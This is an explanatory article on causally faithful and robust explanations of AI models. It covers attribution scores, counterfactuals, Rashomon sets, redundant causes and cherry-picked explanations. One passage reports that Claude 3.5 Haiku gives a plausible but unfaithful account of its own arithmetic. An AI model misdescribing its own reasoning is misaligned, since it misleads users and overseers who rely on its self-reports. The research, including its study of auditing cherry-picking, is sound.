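# Robustness as a condition for causally faithful explanations of AI models

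## What is a causally faithful explanation, and why ask that it be robust?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is causally faithful when it correctly identifies what caused that behaviour. It is robust when it stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a synonym in the input or different random numbers in the analysis. Researchers can check robustness fairly easily, but faithfulness is much harder to check because they have no verified account of what goes on inside a large model to compare the explanation with. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that robustness should help distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

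### Models, behaviours and kinds of explanation

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by giving it examples and making small adjustments to the numbers until its outputs are right. A language model takes in text, split into words or word fragments called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A classifier assigns a probability to each of a few labels. A behaviour is any output or pattern of outputs that somebody wants explained, such as a translation system repeatedly referring to doctors as male.

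Anyone who has a copy of an AI model can follow every multiplication from input to output. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out that this causal record, though complete, is no use to a person who wants to know whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. An explanation has to be far shorter than the record and still get the causes right.

Explanations come in several kinds. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 methods for language-processing models, illustrates most of them with one film review that a classifier labels positive: "This movie is great. I love it." An *attribution* scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. Here "great" and "love" would presumably score highest. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the output to be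 different. For example, replacing "great" with "OK" lowers the probability of "positive". A *self-explanation* is the model's own account in words, perhaps that "great" and "love" show the writer enjoyed the film.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the explanation, produces the behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". They found that internal features (patterns of activity associated with a concept) for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this chain, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from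 a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A deliberate change like this, to an input or an internal part, is called an *intervention*.

### A convincing explanation can be false

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation's faithfulness must be kept separate from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of every number in the network would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we instead asked people which words they would have relied on and gave them their own answer as the explanation, it would be entirely plausible but unconnected with the model.

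Claude 3.5 Haiku can give a plausible but unfaithful explanation of its own arithmetic. When asked for 36 + 59, it answers 95. When asked how, it describes the schoolbook method: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model's internal computation and found two parallel paths instead. One estimates the rough size of the sum ("near 92"), and the other works out the last digit from the numbers' final digits, 6 and 9. The two combine to give 95. The researchers found the same paths when they traced the answer in the conversation that contained the schoolbook account.

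The account of parallel paths is also an explanation, and the tools behind it are imperfect. They analyze a more readable substitute for the original network, and the researchers report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But an intervention supports this account. The same last-digit feature is active in text that isn't obviously about sums, such as a journal citation where the year follows from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the digit the explanation requires. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion piece, suggests that the model describes its own method wrongly because it learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic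 without such help.

An unfaithful explanation of how a model adds numbers is a curiosity, but it matters more when someone relies on it for a serious decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of all. They also argue that human approval can't serve as a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. Usefulness isn't a reliable test either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions,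 even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

### Judging by intervention

Causal faithfulness is faithfulness judged by interventions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, require that the role an explanation gives to an internal state be the role the state plays in producing the output. Finding information inside a model is not enough to meet this standard. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties such as tense and number even when these are irrelevant to the task, so a researcher can find a property in the network that has no influence on the answer.

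The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates what an intervention contributes with a small network that correctly adds three numbers. A researcher hypothesizes that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal in a particular unit, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the subtotal should be 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the subtotal should be 9 and the output is 15. The researcher then runs the first input again, but overwrites the unit with its value from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network must output 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct sum for either input. Getting 14 is one piece of evidence, and agreement across all inputs would establish that the unit plays the role of the subtotal.

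*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the requirement numerical. Choose a family of interventions, such as masking a word. From the explanation's importance scores alone, compute how much the model's raw score for its output ought to change. Then carry out the intervention and measure. The explanation passes if

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. The definition adds that the variables in the explanation must belong to the computation that produces the output, and that the interventions must be of a kind the model's training supports. So causal faithfulness is always relative to something: an explanation might predict the effect of masking words very well and fail badly for some other intervention.

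For self-explanations, which carry no scores, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a yes-or-no test. The test adds one factor to the prompt, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the two answers match.

A test that involves no intervention can pass false explanations as well as true ones. Šekrst and Geld discuss natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a language model turns an internal state into an English description and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that description. Suppose the description is that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents a decision to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the part about "sorry", so the rebuilt state could be just as good without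 the part about bad news. Replacing that part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the rebuilt state. A true description, an empty one and a false one can therefore all pass, although only the true one predicts what will happen when somebody alters the state.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

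For attributions the usual intervention is to delete words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores that have since become standard. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives to its predicted label on the input x, and r for the words that the explanation marks as important. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

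Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when the words marked as important are removed. Sufficiency is how much it falls when *only* those words are kept. Suppose the film review scores 0.95 for "positive", 0.40 without "great" and "love", and 0.90 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, although the second name is confusing because a low sufficiency score means that the words suffice. A negative comprehensiveness score counts against the explanation, because it means that the model became more confident when the words were removed.

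The benchmark's results show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale that runs to 1. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, while a random ranking of the words scored 0.058. The two methods were nearly level on sufficiency.

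These scores are proxies. Cutting the adjectives out of a review makes the text strange, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason. Other proxies rest on other assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. There would be less reason to turn to robustness if the direct tests were more reliable.

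### A neuron that means "doctor", or "male"

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to count as a form of model evaluation alongside benchmark results. For that, they argue, claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable (some test could prove them wrong), reproducible (researchers find the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances) and predictive (researchers can use them to predict what the model will do in new conditions). Robustness is part of reproducibility, and they have in mind cases where an output looks fine but may come from a faulty mechanism.

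Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires a masculine or feminine form, and the model used the masculine *el*. It may have used *el* because the masculine is the default in Spanish, or because the person was a doctor, which would be a bias.

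They suppose a toy training set in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that, when active, causes the model to output the masculine *el*. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to males, since on any sentence resembling the training data it is active exactly when the sentence concerns a doctor, which is also exactly when it concerns a male. Switching the neuron off doesn't show which explanation is right, because *el* should disappear under either one. Only sentences that break the link between profession and gender can separate them.

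| Test sentence | Neuron means "doctor" | Neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is the man | active | active |
| The doctor is the woman | active | inactive |
| The baker is the man | inactive | active |

(The first sentence is from the paper, and the other two extend it.) If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is choosing gender based on profession. If it represents "male", its role in choosing the article does not imply bias, according to Lee and colleagues.

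Clearing the model on that basis seems premature. The stethoscope sentence gives no gender. If the neuron means "male" and was active on that sentence, then something earlier in the network activated it, and that may well have been a response to the word "doctor". An account of one neuron can therefore be correct and still leave the question about the model unanswered.

Lee and colleagues argue that without robustness, several counterfactual interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist and lead to different results. A robust interpretation, they say, "should help uncover causally faithful explanations". In support, they cite the robustness measures that Yin and colleagues proposed in 2021, and they add that faithful, robust explanations from different methods should share some findings. They report no experiment of their own on the point. Their claim about shared findings also assumes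 that robust interpretations are generally faithful, which is what needs to be proved.

Another difficulty is that they seem to use "reproducible" in two senses. When they set out the example, they require a reproducible interpretation to hold on inputs unlike the training data as well as on familiar ones. "Doctor" and "male" can't both pass that test. A page or so later they write that both readings *are* reproducible, and that only their differing predictions on unfamiliar inputs can decide between them. Here the word apparently has a narrower meaning, closer to "comes out the same when someone repeats the analysis".

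Robustness in the wide sense does pick the right reading of the neuron, but only because trying the model on female doctors already tests directly what the neuron responds to. Calling that test "robustness" adds nothing to it. Robustness in the narrow sense is easy to check, but it can't show which reading is right, because both fit the training data however often we repeat the analysis. The claim worth testing is that robustness in the narrow sense is evidence of faithfulness.

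Lee and colleagues concede part of this. They write that falsifiability and reproducibility are "minimal criteria for action, necessary but not sufficient", and that an interpretation must also be predictive to be sufficient. This concession concerns what a researcher needs before acting on an interpretation, which is slightly different from whether the interpretation is true. They also grade four common families of method against these three standards, and none meets all three.

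| Family of methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders: a second network rewrites internal activity as a few active "concepts" from a large learned dictionary | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models: the model must pass its decision through concepts that experts chose | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention weights | no | no | no |
| Probing: a small classifier tries to read a property off the model's internal states | maybe | yes | maybe |

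The grades are the paper's judgement and come without a scoring procedure, so they deserve only modest weight. Still, the only family with a clear "yes" for reproducibility is probing, which by itself doesn't establish causes. Probing finds what information a model contains, but as the evidence on tense and number showed, the model may not use that information.

### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

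"Robustness helps to find faithful explanations" could be a claim of quite different strengths, and different facts would refute each.

It could mean that robustness is *necessary*, so that any unstable explanation must be unfaithful. A single faithful but unstable explanation would refute this, and Lyu and colleagues describe a possible example. Two pictures of a cat differ only in the length of the fur, and a model labels both correctly, relying on body shape in one and on ear shape in the other. A faithful explanation would have to change between the pictures because the model relied on different features.

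It could mean that robustness is *sufficient* for faithfulness in the logical sense (unrelated to the sufficiency score), so that every robust explanation is faithful. Without qualification, this is false. A method that always marks the first word of a text as the most important is completely stable, even when the model doesn't rely on that word. The philosophers of science Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, rule out such cases by requiring similar explanations for similar cases *and* different explanations for cases that really differ. Even so, they accept that several methods can agree and all be wrong.

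Or it could mean that robustness is *evidence* of faithfulness, so a robust explanation is more likely to be faithful than one that fails the test. This holds whenever faithful explanations pass more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all candidate explanations are faithful, and that 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones pass some stability test. Passing then raises the chance that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%. With these numbers, failing is much stronger evidence than passing, but their relative strength would depend on the test and the explanation method. In the limiting cases, robustness is necessary for faithfulness if all faithful explanations pass, and sufficient if no unfaithful ones do.

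Lee and colleagues' wording, "should help uncover", fits the evidential claim best. Schuster and Boge go further by treating their criteria as a precondition for *trusting* an explanation. This still allows some unstable explanations to be faithful, since an explanation can be true before anyone has good reason to rely on it. They argue that when the correct explanation is unknown, consistency is generally the only way to make explanations more trustworthy. But the studies they cite show only that failing the criteria damages trust. They leave it to future experiments, on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known, to measure how strongly passing the criteria correlates with being correct.

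## How can several counterfactual explanations of one behaviour disagree?

Two counterfactual explanations of one behaviour can describe quite different changes and both be true of the model. Disagreement between them therefore often doesn't show that either is wrong, even if agreement between explanations is evidence of faithfulness.

Suppose a bank's model grants a loan if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant can't), or if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10, both in thousands. An applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 12 and no guarantor applies, and the model refuses. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with a guarantor. Another is that she would have got it with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Both are true, but each is incomplete because it leaves out the other way to get the loan. Both changes are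 also minimal, meaning that no part of either would be enough on its own, since the model would still refuse her if she raised her income without reducing her debt.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early and influential paper, already pointed out that one decision may have several counterfactuals, and that a few varied ones may be more helpful than the closest one.

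### Reasons and changes

A *sufficient reason* is a different kind of explanation. It is a set of actual facts from the application that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts might be, and it contains no unnecessary facts. Our applicant has two sufficient reasons. The model refuses her at any level of debt if she has no guarantor and a low income, and at any income if she has no guarantor and a high debt.

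Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the sufficient reasons and the minimal changes determine each other, because the minimal changes are the *minimal hitting sets* of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if dropping any member would make it miss one. The sufficient reasons here are {no guarantor, low income} and {no guarantor, high debt}. We can hit both with the guarantor, which appears in each, or by taking income from one and debt from the other. That gives {guarantor} and {income, debt}, which are the two counterfactual changes. Conversely, to hit {guarantor} and {income, debt} we need the guarantor plus either income or debt, which gives the two sufficient reasons again.

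If a change leaves some sufficient reason untouched, that reason still guarantees refusal, so a change that reverses the refusal must alter something in every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set of features overlaps every sufficient reason, the features outside the set contain no complete reason. They can't guarantee refusal by themselves, so some new values for the features inside the set will produce a different decision. Ignatiev and colleagues took this result from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, and it applies to any model that one can write out in logic.

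The theorem relates *complete* lists, but a refused applicant usually gets only one counterfactual. If she takes it for the whole list, she can infer false reasons from a true counterfactual. If she hears only about the guarantor, she will conclude by the hitting-set rule that lacking a guarantor was enough for refusal. That is false, since someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 5 doesn't need one. If she hears only about income and debt, she will conclude that either a low income or a high debt was enough on its own. That is also false, because a guarantor overrides both.

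Complete lists of sufficient reasons and minimal changes leave less room for disagreement. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal change, so the two lists always contain the same features. The lists are hard to compute, however, because finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as problems grow. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers nevertheless cope in practice, and that deriving sufficient reasons from counterfactual changes is often faster than searching for them directly. Computing the complete lists for a large language model is presumably infeasible.

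### What counts as the smallest change

The bank might try to settle the matter by reporting only the smallest change. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) describe three popular criteria in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. *Sparsity* is the number of features changed, *proximity* is the distance between the original and altered cases, and *plausibility* is how closely the altered case resembles real ones.

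The guarantor explanation is sparser because it changes one feature instead of two. Which explanation is closer to the original case depends on the units. If we count income and debt in thousands and code the guarantor as 0 or 1, the straight-line distance is 1 for the guarantor and √(5² + 2²) ≈ 5.4 for income and debt. But many methods first divide each feature by its range. If incomes span 100 and debts span 50, the distance for income and debt falls to √(0.05² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.06 while the guarantor's stays at 1, so the income and debt explanation becomes much the closer one, although the model hasn't changed. A method that favours plausibility may reject both and propose something like an income of 55 and a debt of 6, because real successful applicants tend to have similar values.

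Brughmans and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They ran ten counterfactual algorithms and two other explanation methods on 40 tabular datasets, with two kinds of classifier and 200 cases per classifier on each dataset, which gave 192,000 explanations. One case was a 26-year-old woman whose income the classifier predicted to be below $50,000. One algorithm changed only her capital gains, from $0 to $8,614. Another changed her record to that of a self-employed 44-year-old man with a doctorate, born in Portugal, and a third found no counterfactual.

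They then worked out how easily someone with all these explanations to choose from could keep a given feature out of sight. On average, 99.6% of a dataset's features were missing from at least one of the counterfactuals for a case. The figure is less startling than it looks, because counterfactuals are short: the sparsest algorithm changed only about 15% of the features, so it left out some 85% without any help. The reverse measure is more telling. The counterfactuals for a case between them changed 62 to 63% of the features on average, so someone who wanted to blame a particular feature could often do that too. (In the loan example both figures are 100%.)

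The duality helps to explain why hiding a feature is so easy. Unless a feature's value is by itself a sufficient reason for the decision, some minimal change does not include that feature.

The amount of disagreement depended considerably on the dataset and the kind of algorithm, but hardly at all on the kind of classifier. Algorithms designed to find plausible cases together covered nearly 60% of the features, compared with 36 to 37% for those designed only to find close cases. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the kind of case the analyst asked for.

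A single algorithm can also produce different counterfactual explanations of the same behaviour. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, attribute this to the way most algorithms search. These algorithms improve a candidate step by step until no small step improves it further, and in a complicated model the search can stop at many different points. Changing the random start or step size, or adding slight noise to the input, can change where it stops.

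Their remedy is to fix the new values in advance. A feature outside its normal range can be replaced only with the nearest end of that range, and the algorithm then looks for all the minimal sets of replacements that change the decision. For our applicant, we could allow an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a guarantor, and the search would return the same two answers every time. This consistency depends on somebody supplying the ranges and assuming that values outside them caused the refusal.

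### Equally accurate models

All of this concerned a single model. Usually the bank could have trained many others that do just as well. Statisticians call a collection of such models a *Rashomon set*, after the film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In symbols it is

R(ε) = {θ : L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε},

where θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers, L for its error on the training data, θ̂ for the best model found, and ε for how much extra error one is prepared to tolerate. The right ε depends on the application, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes, so the number of rivals is partly a matter of choice.

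Equally accurate models may differ in their decisions or in their explanations, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) treats these as separate phenomena. When one model refuses a loan that another would grant, the applicant has grounds to question the decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation. But models can agree on every past decision and still disagree about a counterfactual. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the income threshold moves from 40 to 42, because no past applicant had an income between the two. Both models refuse our applicant. If she spends two years getting her income to 40 and her debt to 10, the new model refuses her again.

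Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, were among the first to study this. Using two credit datasets, they generated recommendations from one model and checked whether these also worked on others of similar accuracy. Two of their methods searched for the smallest change, while a third kept recommendations close to the records of real people. The third method's recommendations required larger changes, but they were more likely to work on the other models in almost every comparison. One example suggests why. An applicant's late payments included three that were 30 to 59 days late and none that were 60 to 89 days late. A smallest-change method recommended reducing the three to two and, absurdly, *adding* two that were 60 to 89 days late. The third method recommended no late payments of any kind.

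Later work found that realism may not be enough. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) look for altered cases where the model's score is high and varies little at nearby points, and they prove that such cases will probably remain valid after ordinary retraining. They also prove that, for any counterfactual, someone can construct a model very similar to the original on which it fails. Any guarantee of robustness must therefore be limited to specified changes to the model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), lists 18 methods for handling changes to a model, but only three for handling a set of equally good models.

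A more recent method tackles the Rashomon set directly. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate it by an ellipsoid, a stretched ball of models centred on the best one, and look for the nearest altered case that even the least favourable model in the ellipsoid would approve. For a linear model, an altered case x passes if

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t.

Here θ̂ᵀx is the best model's score for x, t is the score needed for approval, and H describes how steeply the error rises away from θ̂. The square root is a safety margin that grows with ε, and Turbal and colleagues prove that the required change also grows with ε.

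They tested ElliCE on neural networks, generating rival models in three ways. On one credit dataset, all its recommendations worked on every rival. With the method of Hamman and colleagues, 83% of recommendations worked when the rivals came from retraining, but only about 1% and 0% did under the other two procedures. On a German credit dataset, however, at least 97% of that method's recommendations worked under all three procedures, so a robustness score means little unless the dataset and the rival models are specified. ElliCE's guarantee covers only the ellipsoid, not the true Rashomon set, and for neural networks it allows only the last layer to vary.

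If two models compute their answers differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) therefore seems too quick to question the faithfulness of explanations on the grounds that equally accurate models can yield different explanations of one prediction. Making an explanation robust across models can even make it less accurate about one of them. "Income of 45 and debt of 8" is safer advice for our applicant than "40 and 10", because it would survive retraining. But it is a worse description of the model that refused her, because that model required neither an income of 45 nor a debt of 8.

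### Redundant causes

A second applicant has a guarantor, an income of 50 and a debt of 5, and the model grants the loan. It would still grant the loan if only the guarantor were removed, only the income fell to 30, or only the debt rose to 20. Someone who checked one feature at a time would conclude that nothing in the application caused the approval.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the same problem affects any attempt to find the causes of a neural network's behaviour by removing one thing at a time. In the earlier review, "This movie is great. I love it.", if either "great" or "love" is enough for a positive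 verdict, deleting only one of them changes nothing, and single deletions miss both causes. The two standard scores would then conflict. "Great" would have a comprehensiveness near zero, which suggests that it hardly matters, but a nearly perfect sufficiency score, which suggests that the model needs nothing else.

Inside a network, two neurons may each push a third close to its maximum, so that switching off either one alone has little effect. Mueller expects this because networks are often so redundant that engineers can remove large parts of them with little loss of performance. But Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown such simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in these models usually add up, so each has a measurable share of the effect. It was therefore unknown how often removing one component at a time misses a cause altogether.

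By then, researchers had found a related pattern, *preemption*, in which a backup component acts only when the main one is missing. If the bank's model looked for a guarantor first, and considered income and debt only when there wasn't one, its decisions would match the original rule for every possible applicant. No change to an application could reveal the difference, so we would have to intervene on the model's internal steps. Mueller writes that simple removals would find the main component but not the backup. That can only be right if the backup compensates only partly, because if it compensates fully, removing the main component changes nothing either.

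One remedy is to remove components in combination, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three. Another, which takes fewer tests, is to remove a component where it is active and also switch it on where it isn't. In the loan example, if we give a guarantor to the applicant whom the model refused, the model approves the loan, which shows that guarantors matter. Two analysts can therefore study the same model competently and disagree about whether a feature is a cause, because one removed it from a successful case and the other added it to an unsuccessful one.

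A chain of causes raises a separate difficulty, because C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but without the boulder he would have survived anyway. The same can happen at the bank. Suppose an applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 12, and a clerk asks her to find a guarantor because of the debt. She finds one and gets the loan. The loan depended on the guarantor, and the guarantor depended on the high debt. But if her debt had been 10, nobody would have asked for a guarantor and she would still have got the loan.

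Dependence of this kind is *non-transitive*, and Mueller argues that it should be the normal case in neural networks, where there are usually many paths from one component to another. An analyst then has to decide whether to keep a component that affects an intermediate step but not the final output. The choice changes the explanation. Earlier researchers had mapped how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. Their circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it, because they had kept only components with an effect on the output. Mueller applied the same method again with that feature as the target, and recovered the missing steps: features for particular numbers feed features for lists of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences. The two maps differ because they answer different questions. (Circuits that differ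 even when the question is the same are a matter for a later section.)

### Choosing the convenient explanation

When many true explanations exist, whoever picks one has some power over what the recipient believes. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that this power is unchecked. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) illustrated how much choice there can be with a single loan applicant, for whom ten algorithms gave widely varying counterfactuals.

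In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) try to define cherry-picking and find out whether an outsider could detect it. In their opening example, a bank's model rejects a woman, and the bank tells her that she needed to earn €10,000 more and work two more years. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The bank has said that it prefers explanations with fewer changes, so by its own standard it should have given her the second explanation, which involves only one change.

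An explanation is *cherry-picked* if it doesn't rank first, by the provider's criterion, among all the explanations that the permitted models and methods could produce for that case. This definition only works if somebody fixed the criterion beforehand for honest reasons. If a bank's real criterion is "never mention gender", it always reports the best explanation by that criterion, so the definition never counts it as cherry-picking. A bank can also look at the candidates first and then announce whichever respectable criterion favours the one it likes. A small change can be enough to alter the ranking, as when rescaling income and debt moved the guarantor from first place to second in the earlier example.

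Hinns and colleagues used a dataset of census records to test whether an auditor could detect a hypothetical provider that secretly avoids any counterfactual that changes sex, relationship or marital status. In the situation most favourable to the auditor, the auditor has all the code and can rerun everything. When the provider claimed to choose by distance, ten cases were enough to expose the deception, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to choose by the number of changes, the same ten cases showed nothing wrong, because many explanations tie on that criterion and the provider can choose a tied one that leaves those attributes unchanged. An audit of 100 cases found eight discrepancies.

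Cherry-picking is harder to detect for an auditor who doesn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues made 100 paired comparisons between honest runs and dishonest runs, which avoided the sensitive features, averaging over 500 cases in each run. In 25 of the pairs, the dishonest run had the better score, with fewer changes per explanation. This can happen because the algorithm stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so a narrower search can by chance find one with fewer changes. They prove that detection is impossible when the auditor has only the explanations and there are no limits on which models and methods the provider might have used. A single better explanation proves cherry-picking, but an auditor would have to examine every candidate to rule it out.

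These experiments used one dataset and mostly one algorithm, so we shouldn't expect the exact rates to hold elsewhere. The logical point is more general, and it matters for anyone who wants to treat robustness as evidence. An auditor who reruns the bank's procedure and gets the same explanation has shown only that the procedure can produce it. The bank may have tried fifty other seeds without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore put little faith in detecting such selection afterwards. They want providers to publish their seeds and computing budgets, and industries such as banking to agree on criteria before anyone has seen the explanations.

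### When two explanations really contradict each other

Explanations can differ in many harmless ways, so we need a test for real conflict. A workable one is that two explanations contradict each other only if they predict different outcomes for the same intervention. Brughmans and colleagues come close to this when they observe that every counterfactual is "correct", in that following it does change the decision, but contains only part of the information. Here are four explanations of our first applicant's refusal, with what each implies about three interventions.

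| Explanation | Add a guarantor | Income 40, debt still 12 | Income 40, debt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guarantor would have secured the loan | approve | no prediction | no prediction |
| Income of 40 and debt of 10 would have secured it | no prediction | no prediction | approve |
| The missing guarantor was the only obstacle | approve | refuse | refuse |
| An income of 40 would have been enough | no prediction | approve | no prediction |
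| *What the model does* | *approve* | *refuse* | *approve* |

The explanations in the top two rows never clash, because they concern different interventions. The claim that the lack of a guarantor was the *only* obstacle clashes with the second row in the last column, and running the model shows that the "only" claim is false. That claim also clashes with the claim that an income of 40 would have been enough, but in that case the income claim is false. A lot of apparent disagreement probably arises because people infer an "only" that wasn't stated, as when a bank tells an applicant that a guarantor would have helped and she takes it to mean that nothing else would.

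This test requires the explanations to be about the same model. The thresholds of 40 and 42 describe different models, so they don't contradict each other. The interventions must also be the same, because a model may respond differently to deleting a word than to replacing it with a neutral one.

Background assumptions can also make otherwise compatible explanations conflict. Hinns and colleagues imagine a model that approves people of one gender if they earn more than 50,000 and people of the other gender if they don't. One applicant hears that she would have been approved if she had earned more, and another that he would have been approved if he had earned less. Both explanations can be true of this model, but they conflict if the bank claims that its model is linear, because in a linear model a higher income must push everyone's score in the same direction.

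By this test, the "doctor" and "male" readings of the translation neuron conflict, because they give different predictions for sentences with a female doctor. The test does not flag cherry-picked counterfactuals, because the explanation the bank reports and the one it hides are both true.

The test is hardest to apply to explanations that don't come with predictions. A counterfactual includes an intervention and its outcome, but an attribution is only a list of scores. If one method gives "great" a score of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, they don't contradict each other until someone specifies what a score implies about deleting the word. The same is true of two different sets of attention weights for the same output.

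## Does a rival explanation discredit the first?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) easily found very different attention weights that gave the same output, and concluded that the original weights didn't explain that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that weights which no trained model had produced weren't a genuine rival to the originals, and that an output may have more than one explanation anyway.

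### Attention in a text classifier

Both pairs worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models. A recurrent network of this kind reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position. The attention component scores every hidden state and converts the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If h₁ to h_T are the hidden states and α₁ to α_T are their weights, the network computes the weighted average

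h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T,

and a final layer turns h into a prediction. Training adjusts all these parts together.

Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is", but a vector can combine information from several words, so colouring each word by its weight may not show which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language account of their work, imagine that the vector at "movie" comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A large weight at that position wouldn't show that the word "movie" was important, because the network may have been using "good".

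### Different weights, nearly the same prediction

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the predictions. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

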